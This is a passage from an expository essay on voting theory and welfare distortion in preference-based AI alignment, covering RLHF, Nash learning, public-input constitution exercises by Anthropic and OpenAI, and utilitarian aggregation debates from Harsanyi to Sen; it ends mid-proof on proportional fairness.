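In these terms, RLHF has the same impact as a lottery that draws a random rater for each question and gives the answer she would choose, provided that each question is as common in training as in use. Here the trained model reproduces the reward model's predicted probabilities, so a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes a 60 to 40 split in its answers. The Borda result describes stronger optimisation, since the model gives the Borda winner every time only if training pushes it all the way to the highest reward.

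The lottery can do badly when a few people have much more at stake than others. Suppose 90 raters each gain 1 from the first of two responses and 10 raters each lose 20. If raters make no mistakes, the lottery picks the first response 90% of the time, and total welfare is 44 lower than with a coin toss. Always picking the second response would make total welfare 55 higher than with a coin toss. Without a cap on utilities, the ratio between the best possible welfare and the lottery's has no upper limit.

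A developer can also require that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen level. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model under this condition maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below that level.

The researchers compare these methods on the choices of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a data set of preferences between language model responses. Some people are worse off than with a coin toss, both under RLHF and when the model maximises total welfare. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevents this but lowers the average, mainly because a few people's preferences conflict with most others'. Across this and three other data sets, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, following the choice of a randomly drawn person loses only a limited part of the highest possible total welfare, because these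 data sets don't contain the extreme minorities of the worst-case example. The researchers got these results from preferences they fitted using a small number of features (15 for Community Alignment), and did not train any language models.

### Experiments with people who disagree

It is hard to find experiments that train models with these methods and then measure how satisfied people with different preferences are with the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some links between social choice and newer training methods appear only in preprints and are not settled practice.

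The closest test of distortion comes from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare directly with held-out ratings. For each group of people, they divided the welfare of the best single lottery over coffees for that group by the welfare each method achieved. In the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, so the group lost roughly 22% and 7% of the achievable welfare.

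Their method can give different groups different coffees, even if the groups overlap, while Nash learning gives everyone the same lottery. Much of the improvement may therefore come from personalisation, which doesn't help when everyone must get the same result. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case limit for Nash learning. The losses they measured are well below that limit for a β of 5, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among open-ended texts. A second, exploratory test used six answers to one question, with ratings generated by a language model.

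Studies that train language models usually measure something other than raters' welfare. *RE-PO* (2025) trained two models on MultiPref, a data set with 227 human raters who often disagree, and estimated how reliable each rater was. Giving less weight to apparently unreliable raters raised a Llama model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%. But an automated judge scores this benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the 227 raters would prefer the new model. Some of the raters who lost influence may have held minority views rather than been careless.

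*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests a practical version of Nash learning on two openly available models, but language models also supply the preferences. It found no earlier independent replication of this version. All the earlier published results came from one base model and one proprietary annotator.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites some evidence, from Ali and colleagues, that the behaviour a model learns depends on how disagreement among raters is treated, which raters are chosen, and what rating scale they use. To find out whether Nash learning serves people better than RLHF, researchers would have to train language models with each method on comparisons from the same group of raters who disagree, then ask those raters how much they value the answers.

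## Combining public judgements into a model specification, 2023 to 2026

In reward training, raters compare answers, and nobody writes down the rule that their choices imply. Some developers also train models on a constitution or model specification, which is a written description of how a model should behave. Writing the rules down doesn't avoid the voting problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a text also comes from combining people's preferences over principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

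Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people to help with these texts.

### Voting on statements for Anthropic's chatbot

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 US adults took part. A survey company recruited them to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative". Only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI could join, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilots.

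Participants used Polis, where they could answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. After voting on at least 30, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. The organisers give an average of 34 votes per person, but that matches the average number of votes per statement. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

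To choose among these, the organisers first used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 90% of each group scores 0.81, while one supported by everyone in group A and half of group B scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues worked down from the highest-scoring statement until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Three people merged similar statements, and the team reworded the results as training instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

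The public text shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The team trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's text for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which means it won about 53% of comparisons. These raters were not the participants, and the team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its text.

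### Ranking responses for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its model specification the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a larger process with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. A third lived in the US, and all could read English.

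Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not vote on rules. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different views on how best to answer, and the other came from its GPT-4o model.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model read the Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

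OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model proposed changes, tested them with the ranker and kept those that raised agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

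The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much participants agreed with each other. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, no single ranking can agree with more than 80% of them about that pair. The figure also gives equal weight to a mild preference and a strong objection. Suppose "agreement" means the share of pairs that the ranker and a participant put in the same order. A process that maximises agreement on each prompt will then rank a response first whenever it beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. Any rule that does this has unbounded distortion on the unit-sum scale.

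Both companies have since published on the subject. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic released an 84-page constitution for its Claude models. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution aims to instil the values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment.

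### A thousand texts from ten clauses

If a specification can include or omit each of ten clauses, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible specifications. If each of these is an option in a vote, the number of options, m, is 1,024, √m is 32, and m² is about a million. With 95 clauses, there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ possible specifications.

These figures describe how the worst-case loss grows on the unit-sum scale for the best lottery and the best deterministic rule. The worst cases require voters who give all their points to one or two exact texts and see no value in a version that differs by a single clause, so the figures don't imply that a public vote on ten clauses would lose all but a millionth of the available welfare.

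A more realistic voter might divide 100 points among the ten clauses according to how much each matters to her, and get a clause's points whenever the text treats that clause as she wishes. Any text and its exact opposite are then worth a total of 100 points to each voter, so a text chosen uniformly at random is worth 50 points to her on average. Since no text can be worth more than 100 points to her, the random text's expected welfare is at least half that of the best text, however many clauses there are.

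Real preferences probably lie between these two cases. If one clause lets the model discuss drug doses, someone may accept it only when another clause requires a warning. The value of the text to that person is then not a simple sum of the values of its clauses.

Ten clauses that can each be accepted or rejected make 1,024 possible texts, which is too many for anyone to rank. A full ranking would take about 8,770 bits from each voter, compared with 10 bits for a yes or no on each clause. This is a strong practical reason to vote on clauses separately, as in Anthropic's exercise.

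### Why voting clause by clause can fail

Suppose the participants form ten equal groups, and each group badly wants a different clause. One group might want the model to work well with screen readers, and another might want it to use a particular dialect when asked. Each clause makes the model's answers slightly longer, so everyone outside the group that wants it weakly opposes it. Each participant gives 91 of her 100 points to her own group's clause and 1 point to rejecting each of the other nine.

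All ten clauses lose by 90% to 10%. The following table compares the resulting text with the one that includes every clause.

| Points for each participant | All ten clauses rejected | All ten included |
|---|---|---|
| From her own clause | 0 | 91 |
| From the other nine | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 91 |

Every participant would get about ten times as many points from the text that loses every vote as from the text that wins. If the weak preferences are worth 0.1 points each instead of 1, the factor is 110, and it grows without limit as they shrink further. Tossing a coin for each clause would give everyone 50 points on average, far more than voting does.

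On the unit-sum scale, a 90% majority between two options limits the loss to a factor of 1.22. That guarantee assumes all voters have the same amount at stake, but here a clause's supporters have 91 times as much at stake as its opponents.

Voting on amendments to a complete draft doesn't help either. If the draft contains all ten clauses, a motion to delete any one of them passes by 90% to 10%, because only one group objects. Motions to delete the other nine then pass the same way, although everyone prefers the original draft to an empty one. These majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

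Group-aware consensus also rejects all ten clauses, since hardly anyone outside the supporting group agrees with them. The score protects a group from clauses it opposes, but it can still leave out a clause the group needs. It also counts "pass" as not agreeing. If 80% of each group agree with a statement and the rest pass, the score is 0.64 and the statement is rejected, although nobody objects. If 86% of each group agree and 14% object strongly, the score is 0.74 and the statement is accepted.

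Omitting a statement also leaves the model's behaviour on that issue to the rest of its training. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two statements that were left out of the public constitution because the opinion groups did not agree on them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model still has to answer questions where these values conflict.

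### Choosing k items from a list of m

Selecting 95 ideas from a longer list resembles electing a committee, which researchers call multiwinner voting. Caragiannis and colleagues studied how much welfare a rule can lose when it picks k of m items using only rankings. They assumed that each voter values the chosen set as much as her favourite item in it.

A simple deterministic rule picks the k items with the most first places. As in the argument for Plurality, those first places guarantee a minimum welfare, which here is nk/m². Only voters whose favourites are not in the set can gain from a different set. These voters make up at most (m − k)/m of the electorate and each gains at most 1, so the distortion is at most 1 + m(m − k)/k.

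A lottery that picks k of the m items uniformly at random includes any given item with probability k/m, so it loses at most a factor of m/k. In 2022, Borodin, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* that the best lottery's loss grows like the smaller of m/k and the square root of m. The table gives a range for the lowest loss any rule can guarantee with 100 items.

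| Items chosen out of 100 | Deterministic rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,901 to 5,001 | 5 to 20 |
| 5 | 284 to 1,901 | 5 to 20 |
| 10 | 118 to 901 | 5 to 10 |
| 50 | 101 | 1.9 to 2 |
| 90 | 12.1 | about 1.1 |

Choosing more items helps less than one might expect, because the best possible set also improves. Even when a deterministic rule chooses 50 of 100 items, the best set of 50 can give voters 101 times as much welfare. This happens if the voters whose favourites were chosen value all 100 items equally, while the other voters value only their favourites, which the rule left out.

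If each of the 275 statements in Anthropic's exercise is treated as one idea, the formula limits the welfare loss from a deterministic choice of 95 to a factor of 522. A blind draw of 95 would lose at most a factor of 2.9, but it would also have had about a one-in-three chance of including "AI should be an ordained minister", which participants rejected. The worst-case figures are therefore a poor reason to prefer the blind draw here.

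The model also fits a specification badly in two ways. It gives every item a value of zero or more, so a clause can be useless to someone but never harmful. It also counts only the value of each participant's favourite clause in the text. Since the rest of the text applies to her too, adding up the clauses' values seems more natural. Caragiannis and colleagues count only the favourite partly because sums can favour majorities. Suppose three of five voters spread their points over the same five items, and the other two spread theirs over five different ones. If five items are chosen, the highest total comes from choosing the three voters' items, which leaves the other two with nothing.

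The spatial model also gives constant bounds on distortion when choosing a set of items. According to *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (2025), if a voter's dissatisfaction with a set is the sum of their distances to its items, choosing k items by repeating a single-winner rule k times preserves that rule's distortion. Plurality Veto can therefore choose any number of items with a distortion of at most 3, if voters and clauses can be accurately represented as points in a space.

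### Who shortens the list

An organiser can reduce the possible welfare loss by putting only a few complete drafts to a vote. With ten drafts instead of 1,024, the square root of the number of options falls from 32 to about 3, and the square falls from about a million to 100. These figures cover only the loss compared with the best draft on the list. If the best possible text has four times the welfare of the best listed draft, and the vote loses a factor of 2, the total loss is a factor of 8. Whoever chooses the drafts can cause the factor of 4, and it will not show up in the ballots.

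OpenAI limited the possible welfare loss by showing four responses per prompt. With four options, the best deterministic rule can lose a factor of between 5 and 9 in welfare, and the best lottery can lose a factor of little more than 2. But participants who disliked all four responses could rank only those four, though they could also write down what they would have preferred.

*The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (2022) contains a method that could take this choice away from the developer. If every possible set of items is an option, choosing 10 of 100 items gives about 17 trillion options. The paper proves that in its spatial model, at least one voter's k favourite items have a social cost at most 3 times the minimum, so the rule only has to consider one set per voter. A single-winner rule with a distortion of 3 can then choose among these sets, for a total factor of at most 9.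 A specification exercise could similarly ask each participant to mark her preferred text and hold the vote only on those texts. The proof wouldn't cover people whose objections don't behave like distances.

Participants can also rank fewer texts. Borodin and colleagues proved that a lottery needs only each voter's top √m of m options to keep the worst-case welfare loss growing as slowly as possible as m increases. With 1,024 texts, each participant would rank their top 32, and welfare would fall by at most a factor of 128, compared with 64 for the stable lottery rule, which uses full rankings.

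These 32 texts may be uninformative, though. If each clause matters to a voter twice as much as the next, her top 32 are her ideal text and the 31 variants that change only the five clauses she cares about least. The ballot then shows where she stands on the five clauses she cares about most, but not which of them she would give up first.

### Who merges the duplicates

On an agree-or-disagree ballot, similar statements don't take votes from each other, unlike similar candidates under Plurality. Similar statements still matter because a principle that appears several times in a constitution can have more influence in training than one that appears once. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

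Merging duplicate statements removes the extra weight they give an idea, but it also loses information, because an idea submitted by a hundred people then counts as much as an idea submitted by one. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice. It merged them because participants saw only some of the statements, so the number of duplicates could depend as much on what people happened not to see as on how many people wanted something.

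Anthropic combined statements against racist remarks, against encouraging racism, and against discrimination by race or sexual preference into one principle, but nobody voted on the merged wording. Most people who support one of these statements probably support the others. Merging is riskier when one statement in a group is contested, because it can then enter the text through support for the others.

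### Asking how much a clause matters

In the example with ten groups, one extra question would prevent the loss. If participants can divide 100 points among the clauses, each clause gets 910 points in favour and 90 against per 100 participants, so all ten pass. Even asking participants which clause matters most to them would show the organisers that each group wants something different.

A fixed budget of points limits how much participants can exaggerate, but a participant who expects her favourite clause to pass anyway can still gain by putting her points on other clauses.

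The organiser can also ask people to sort statements into a few piles by value. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) studies ballots where each voter reports which two thresholds an item's value lies between, and the thresholds are the same for all voters. Its deterministic rule counts every item at the lower end of its range and picks the set with the highest total welfare. With m items and t thresholds, the rule's distortion is at most 2 × (2m)^(1/t). For 100 items, this bound is 400 with one threshold, about 28 with two and about 12 with three. The guarantee holds for any number of chosen items, whether a voter's benefit from the set is the sum of the items' values or only the value of her favourite item in it.

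An "agree" button resembles a ballot with one threshold, except that each participant sets her own. One person agrees with anything harmless, and another only with what she considers important. The guarantee of Latifian and colleagues requires everyone to use the same threshold on the unit-sum scale, so adding a "strongly agree" button would help only if the instructions gave it a common meaning, such as a limit on how often each person may use it.

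### A lottery over responses

Few people would accept a specification drawn at random. If the lottery gave one text a 60% chance and another a 40% chance, a developer could instead have the model follow the first in 60% of conversations and the second in the other 40%.

This seems reasonable for matters of style, such as whether answers are brief or detailed by default. It is much less attractive for advice on abortion or self-harm, where two people could ask the same question and get answers based on opposite principles. Giving most people a safe answer also doesn't help the person who gets a dangerous one.

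The average score also depends on which lottery is used. In the example with ten groups, the model could follow the ideal text of a randomly drawn participant in each conversation. Each ideal text contains only one group's clause, so participants would get 17.2 points on average, compared with 91 if the text included every group's clause.

Letting people choose for themselves may serve their different wants better than a random choice would. OpenAI writes that future work could define several defaults that reflect different values. People would then need to decide collectively only which rules affect others besides the user, and what those rules should be.

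### Sampling, wording and the developer's final say

Distortion is arguably a minor worry in exercises like these. Participants in Anthropic's exercise mostly agreed with each other. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. If most people want much the same thing and nobody has far more at stake than others, any sensible voting rule will produce much the same text.

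Decisions outside the vote affected which statements were included. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and removed about three-quarters of them. The list was limited to 95 ideas based on the length of Anthropic's existing text. The median score was 0.70 and the cut-off score was 0.723, so a slightly lower cut-off would have admitted many more statements.

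Chance also affected which statements passed. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the final 275 statements, each would have had about 139 votes on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. For a statement near the cut-off, the standard error of the score would then be about 0.05, more than twice the distance between the median score and the cut-off. Another sample of the same size could have changed whether many statements passed.

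The training process also affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models apologised in reply to a simple "hey" because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, which it concluded was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on those prompts. Half the concepts in the two constitutions differed, yet Anthropic found only one clear difference between the models in its tests, the small one in social bias. A better voting rule might therefore have even less effect on measured behaviour. But these tests did not measure whether the people who wanted a particular clause got what they wanted.

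The developer also makes the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers weighed participants' preferences against existing safety policy, other planned changes and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as large-scale political persuasion. They were less likely to accept changes to the highest-priority rules. These may be good reasons, but a voting guarantee doesn't cover what the developer does with the result.

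Some critics think the exercises address too small a part of the problem. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that a few people usually make the important choices in AI development, and argue for collective input at every stage, beginning with whether to build a system at all. They add that a democratic process should also decide whose preferences count for more at each stage. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that a company's constitution cannot replace them.

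For most clauses in these two exercises, then, sampling and editing probably mattered more than the choice of voting rule, but the contested clauses are different. OpenAI found the most disagreement over political and sexual content, where some people may well have much more at stake than others. Neither exercise turned strength of preference into a number that affected the result, although OpenAI's participants could describe it in their written explanations. A larger sample reduces chance errors, and published criteria make moderation easier to check, but neither reduces the distortion caused by ballots that leave out strength of preference.

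Both organisers published their data, so researchers can check how much the voting rule matters. They could rescore Anthropic's 275 statements by simple majority, or with three opinion groups instead of two, and count how many of the 95 ideas change. To learn whether a minority with strong preferences lost out, they would have to ask the participants how much the missing clauses matter to them.

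## Where adding up utilities fails for contested values

A rule with low distortion guarantees a large share of the highest total utility any option could provide. That guarantee matters only if total utility is a good measure of how well a group has chosen, and many people would deny that it is when the choice concerns abortion, assisted dying or free speech.

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he conceded that economists had refuted the naive version, which measures and compares people's utilities by intuition. He instead derived the sum from assumptions about risk.

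### What Harsanyi proved

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three premises for a fixed group of people:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles, from worse to better for her, follows expected utility theory. One can therefore give every outcome a number, her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so that the better of two gambles for her is always the one with the higher average.
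2. The overall ranking of gambles, from worse to better for the group, also follows expected utility theory.
3. A gamble that is at least as good as another for everybody is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow the sum of everyone's utilities, measured on suitable scales.

Suppose outcome A gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, outcome B gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and outcome C gives each of them 5. A coin toss between A and B gives each of them 5 on average, so it is as good as C for each of them and, by the third premise, as good as C overall. If A and B are equally good overall, the coin toss is as good as either. So C is no better than A, although it treats Ann and Bob equally. As Greaves notes, anyone who values equality for its own sake therefore has a principled reason to reject the third premise.

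In his other argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. If she maximises her expected utility, she chooses the outcome with the highest average utility. John Rawls replied that a person in that position would choose the outcome in which the worst-off do best.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it establishes utilitarianism. They argued that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe which gambles are better for a person, but her well-being might follow a different scale. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about words. Her defence covers how to measure one person's well-being but doesn't address how to compare two people's.

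That comparison is the main gap for voting. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 describes her preferences between gambles just as well, but gives her ten times as much influence on the sum. Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable scales exist, but not which ones they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite it to justify maximising a weighted sum when training AI models, but the weights have to come from somewhere else.

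### Reasons for giving everyone the same scale

Researchers usually fill the gap by normalising utilities, most often to the unit-sum scale. Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 is an older idea than the research on distortion. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited it in 1951 to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan.

Aziz's 2019 paper *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* collects seven reasons for normalising utilities. Several match the defence by Boutilier and colleagues that every voter has the same number of points and nobody counts for more by using larger numbers. One reason, which Aziz calls "somewhat 'self-serving'", is that researchers have little hope of proving good guarantees without normalisation.

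His last reason avoids comparing different people's utilities. Suppose the winner has at least 1/d of the highest possible total on a normalised scale. Then no alternative can give everybody more than d times as much utility as the winner does, because its total would be more than d times the winner's. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect whether an alternative gives her more than d times as much, so this guarantee holds on every scale.

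For a single winner, however, the guarantee is very weak. Any option that even one person ranks first meets it with d = 1, since no other option can give that person more utility. This is true even if the option would be disastrous for everyone else.

### One commitment against many

Under the unit-sum scale, a person who cares about more things has fewer points for each. Suppose 30 people care only about keeping a clause on assisted dying out of a model specification. Another 70 want the clause in, but care equally about three other clauses. If everyone has 100 points, each of the 30 puts 100 on the assisted dying clause and each of the 70 puts 25 on it. The clause loses by 3,000 points to 1,750, even though the 70 may feel just as strongly about assisted dying as the 30 do.

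Another common scale can reverse the result. Here 100 people choose among three drafts, and the larger group likes two of them.

| | Draft x | Draft y | Draft z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 40 people, on either scale | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of 60 people, unit-range | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Each of 60 people, unit-sum | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Total, unit-range | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Total, unit-sum | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

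Draft y has the highest total on the unit-range scale, but draft x has the highest on the unit-sum scale. If the organiser drops draft z, which loses on either scale, y beats x by 60 to 40 on both. So when a rule comes close to the best total on one scale, the draft with that total may not be the best on the other.

Defenders of the sum reply that people compare each other's utilities all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who asks which friend would enjoy it most. Adding up utilities requires comparing only such gains and losses, whereas Rawls's rule requires comparing overall levels of well-being. Harsanyi thinks we estimate another person's utility from her circumstances and psychology, and that these estimates are meaningful even though they are often wrong. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal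 Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons, using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice.

The reply works well for concert tickets and hospital waiting times. But Harsanyi himself doubts that we can always judge how much others gain from cultural activities we don't understand, such as an esoteric form of abstract art. He is reassured that few public decisions depend on such comparisons. Votes on moral questions probably do depend on them, because people on each side often find the other side's convictions hard to understand. Counting noticeable increases in happiness doesn't help much either, since a person may oppose a practice that doesn't affect how she feels from day to day.

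### Values that people hold as absolute

Some people would reject any text that permits torture, whatever else it improved. On a finite list of texts, one can still assign numbers that match such a person's ranking, but they may not match her choices under risk. Suppose the best acceptable text is worth 1 to her, the worst acceptable text 0, and a forbidden text minus one million. These numbers imply that she would swap the worst acceptable text for a gamble on the best one if the chance of getting the forbidden text was below about one in a million. If she refuses the gamble however small that chance is, no finite utility for the forbidden text fits her preferences. Her preferences then violate Harsanyi's first premise, and his theorem does not cover a group that includes her.

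The unit-sum scale also gives odd results for such people. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts allow something that 40 people consider absolutely wrong, and that these people are indifferent among the other 50. Each of them gives every acceptable text 1/50 of a point, so each acceptable text has a welfare of 0.8. If one enthusiast values only one of the texts they object to, that text gets a full point and has the highest welfare on the list. On the unit-range scale, each acceptable text would have a welfare of 40, and the enthusiast's text would have a welfare of 1.

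A utilitarian can point out that few people act consistently on absolute values. Someone who calls human life priceless still drives to the shops, which slightly raises the risk of killing a pedestrian. Infinite utilities would also make the sum useless, since one absolutist could decide every vote and two on opposite sides would leave the total undefined. Any workable sum therefore has to limit how much one person can lose. People who hold a value as absolute reject that limit, so an analyst who picks a scale rejects their view before anyone votes.

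### Preferences about how other people live

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Amartya Sen, 1970) describes two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would improve the prude's character. His second choice is to read it himself.

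If each man may decide what he reads, "nobody reads the book" ranks above "the prude reads it" because the prude prefers that, and "the other man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it" because the other man prefers that. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man, so the rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that no procedure can always avoid such cycles if it follows unanimous preferences and leaves at least two people one private decision each.

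The sum avoids the cycle by ignoring the private decisions. Suppose each man values his first choice at 1, his second at 0.6 and his third at 0:

| | Prude | Other man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The prude reads it | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| The other man reads it | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Total utility is highest when the prude reads a book he would rather not read and the other man goes without one he wants.

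Votes on AI behaviour raise the same problem when participants care about what a model tells other adults. Suppose 95 people each lose 1 point because the model discusses sexual health with strangers, and 5 people each gain 10 points from those discussions. Adding up utilities favours a ban by 95 points to 50, but if only the users' own benefits count, the discussions are allowed. A participant who dislikes receiving such answers may submit the same ballot as one who dislikes others receiving them, so rankings cannot be used to tell the two apart.

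In later work, Harsanyi responded by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. This removes some of the worst cases, but the prude in Sen's example needn't be malicious, and many people who object to what others read sincerely believe that it harms them. Excluding every preference about other people would remove too much, such as the wish that a model should not help strangers build weapons, so someone has to decide which of these preferences to count before adding up utilities.

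### Small gains for many, a large loss for one

Counting intensity often protects minorities. In several earlier examples, a small group badly needed the option with the highest welfare, but the majority narrowly voted it down. The protection ends when enough other people gain. On the unit-sum scale, 101 people who each gain 0.01 points outweigh one person who loses all her points. Most people think that a right not to be defamed or tortured should hold no matter how many others would enjoy the result.

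Rule utilitarians, including Harsanyi, reply that one should add up the effects of general rules rather than single acts. A society that reliably respects rights gives people the large benefit of being able to plan their lives without fear. This is a strong defence of familiar rights, but it makes each right depend on a calculation. Distortion bounds also don't show who bears the losses, since two options can have the same total utility even if only one of them ruins somebody.

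In tests by Wojtowicz and colleagues, maximizing total utility left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Welfare varied more from person to person when the researchers assumed that people choose more consistently. Participants mostly differed in how strongly they held similar preferences in the data on kidney allocation and food donations, but they wanted opposite things in the data on trolley problems and language model responses. Disagreement over contested values is usually of the second kind, where one person's gain is more likely to be another's loss.

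### Judgements about what is true or right

When a person marks an answer as false, adding up utilities wrongly treats her mark as a report that she would benefit from a different answer.

Unanimity can mislead when it rests on factual beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a model to give detailed advice on fasting. Ann wants more people to fast and is sure the advice will encourage them. Bob wants fewer people to fast and is sure the details will put them off. At least one of them is wrong about the effect and would change sides after learning this. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who reject Harsanyi's third premise in such cases. They argue that people's factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference as their tastes, on which they are the final authority.

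For factual questions, a vote has another purpose, to pool evidence. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. Intensity should count here only if people who feel strongly also know more. A rule that gives more weight to a passionate minority may protect the minority's welfare but make the answer less accurate.

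Moral judgements are harder to classify. If moral questions have correct answers, votes on them are also evidence, though nobody can check whether they are right. If there are no correct answers, a utilitarian can still count how much people value living under rules they endorse. That counts their distress at losing the vote but ignores their reasons, which may seem strange to a participant who has argued that a clause is unjust.

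### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, or the n-th root of that product for n people. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10, so the order of the options stays the same and there is no need to choose between unit-sum and unit-range normalization.

Each of the three drafts above has a product of zero if chosen alone, because somebody gives it 0. Comparing products becomes useful when the group can divide something, such as a budget, or choose by lottery. If x, y and z are the drafts' shares, each of the 40 people gets x and each of the 60 gets y + 0.8z on the unit-range scale. The product is highest when draft x gets 40%, draft y gets 60% and draft z gets nothing. The unit-sum scale gives the same division. Maximizing the sum would instead give everything to y on the unit-range scale and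 everything to x on the unit-sum scale.

Ebadian and colleagues study Nash welfare together with a stricter measure called proportional fairness. It compares a lottery with each rival option by dividing each person's utility for that option by her expected utility from the lottery, then averaging these ratios over everyone. The lottery's score is the highest of these averages, and 1 is perfect. The score is infinite if the lottery gives somebody nothing while another option would give her something. In the 40/60 split, draft x raises the utility of 40% of people by a factor of 2.5 and leaves the rest with nothing, for an average of 1. The average is also 1 for draft y and 0.8 for draft z, so the lottery's score is 1.

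A low score also keeps the division close to the core. A division is in the core if no group, using only its proportional share of the budget, could make some of its members better off and none worse off. Suppose 40% of the people could use 40% of the budget to give each member of their group more than α times their current utility. Spending the whole budget in the same way would give each of them more than 2.5α times their current utility. The average of these ratios over everyone would then exceed α even if the other 60% got nothing, so the division's score would exceed α. A score of at most α therefore rules this out. It also limits the loss in Nash welfare to a factor of α, since a geometric average never exceeds an ordinary one.

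### Fair shares from rankings alone

With full knowledge of utilities, there is always a lottery that scores 1. Ebadian and colleagues prove that rankings alone are enough to guarantee a score of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), where m is the number of options.

1. Fix a lottery and a rival option. In the worst case for the lottery, a voter values everything she ranks at least as high as the rival equally, and the rest at zero. Her ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that the lottery draws something she ranks at least that high.
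2. As in the proof that stable lotteries exist, the minimax theorem lets one assume that the adversary first announces the probability of picking each rival. The lottery can then copy these probabilities half the time and draw blindly the other half.
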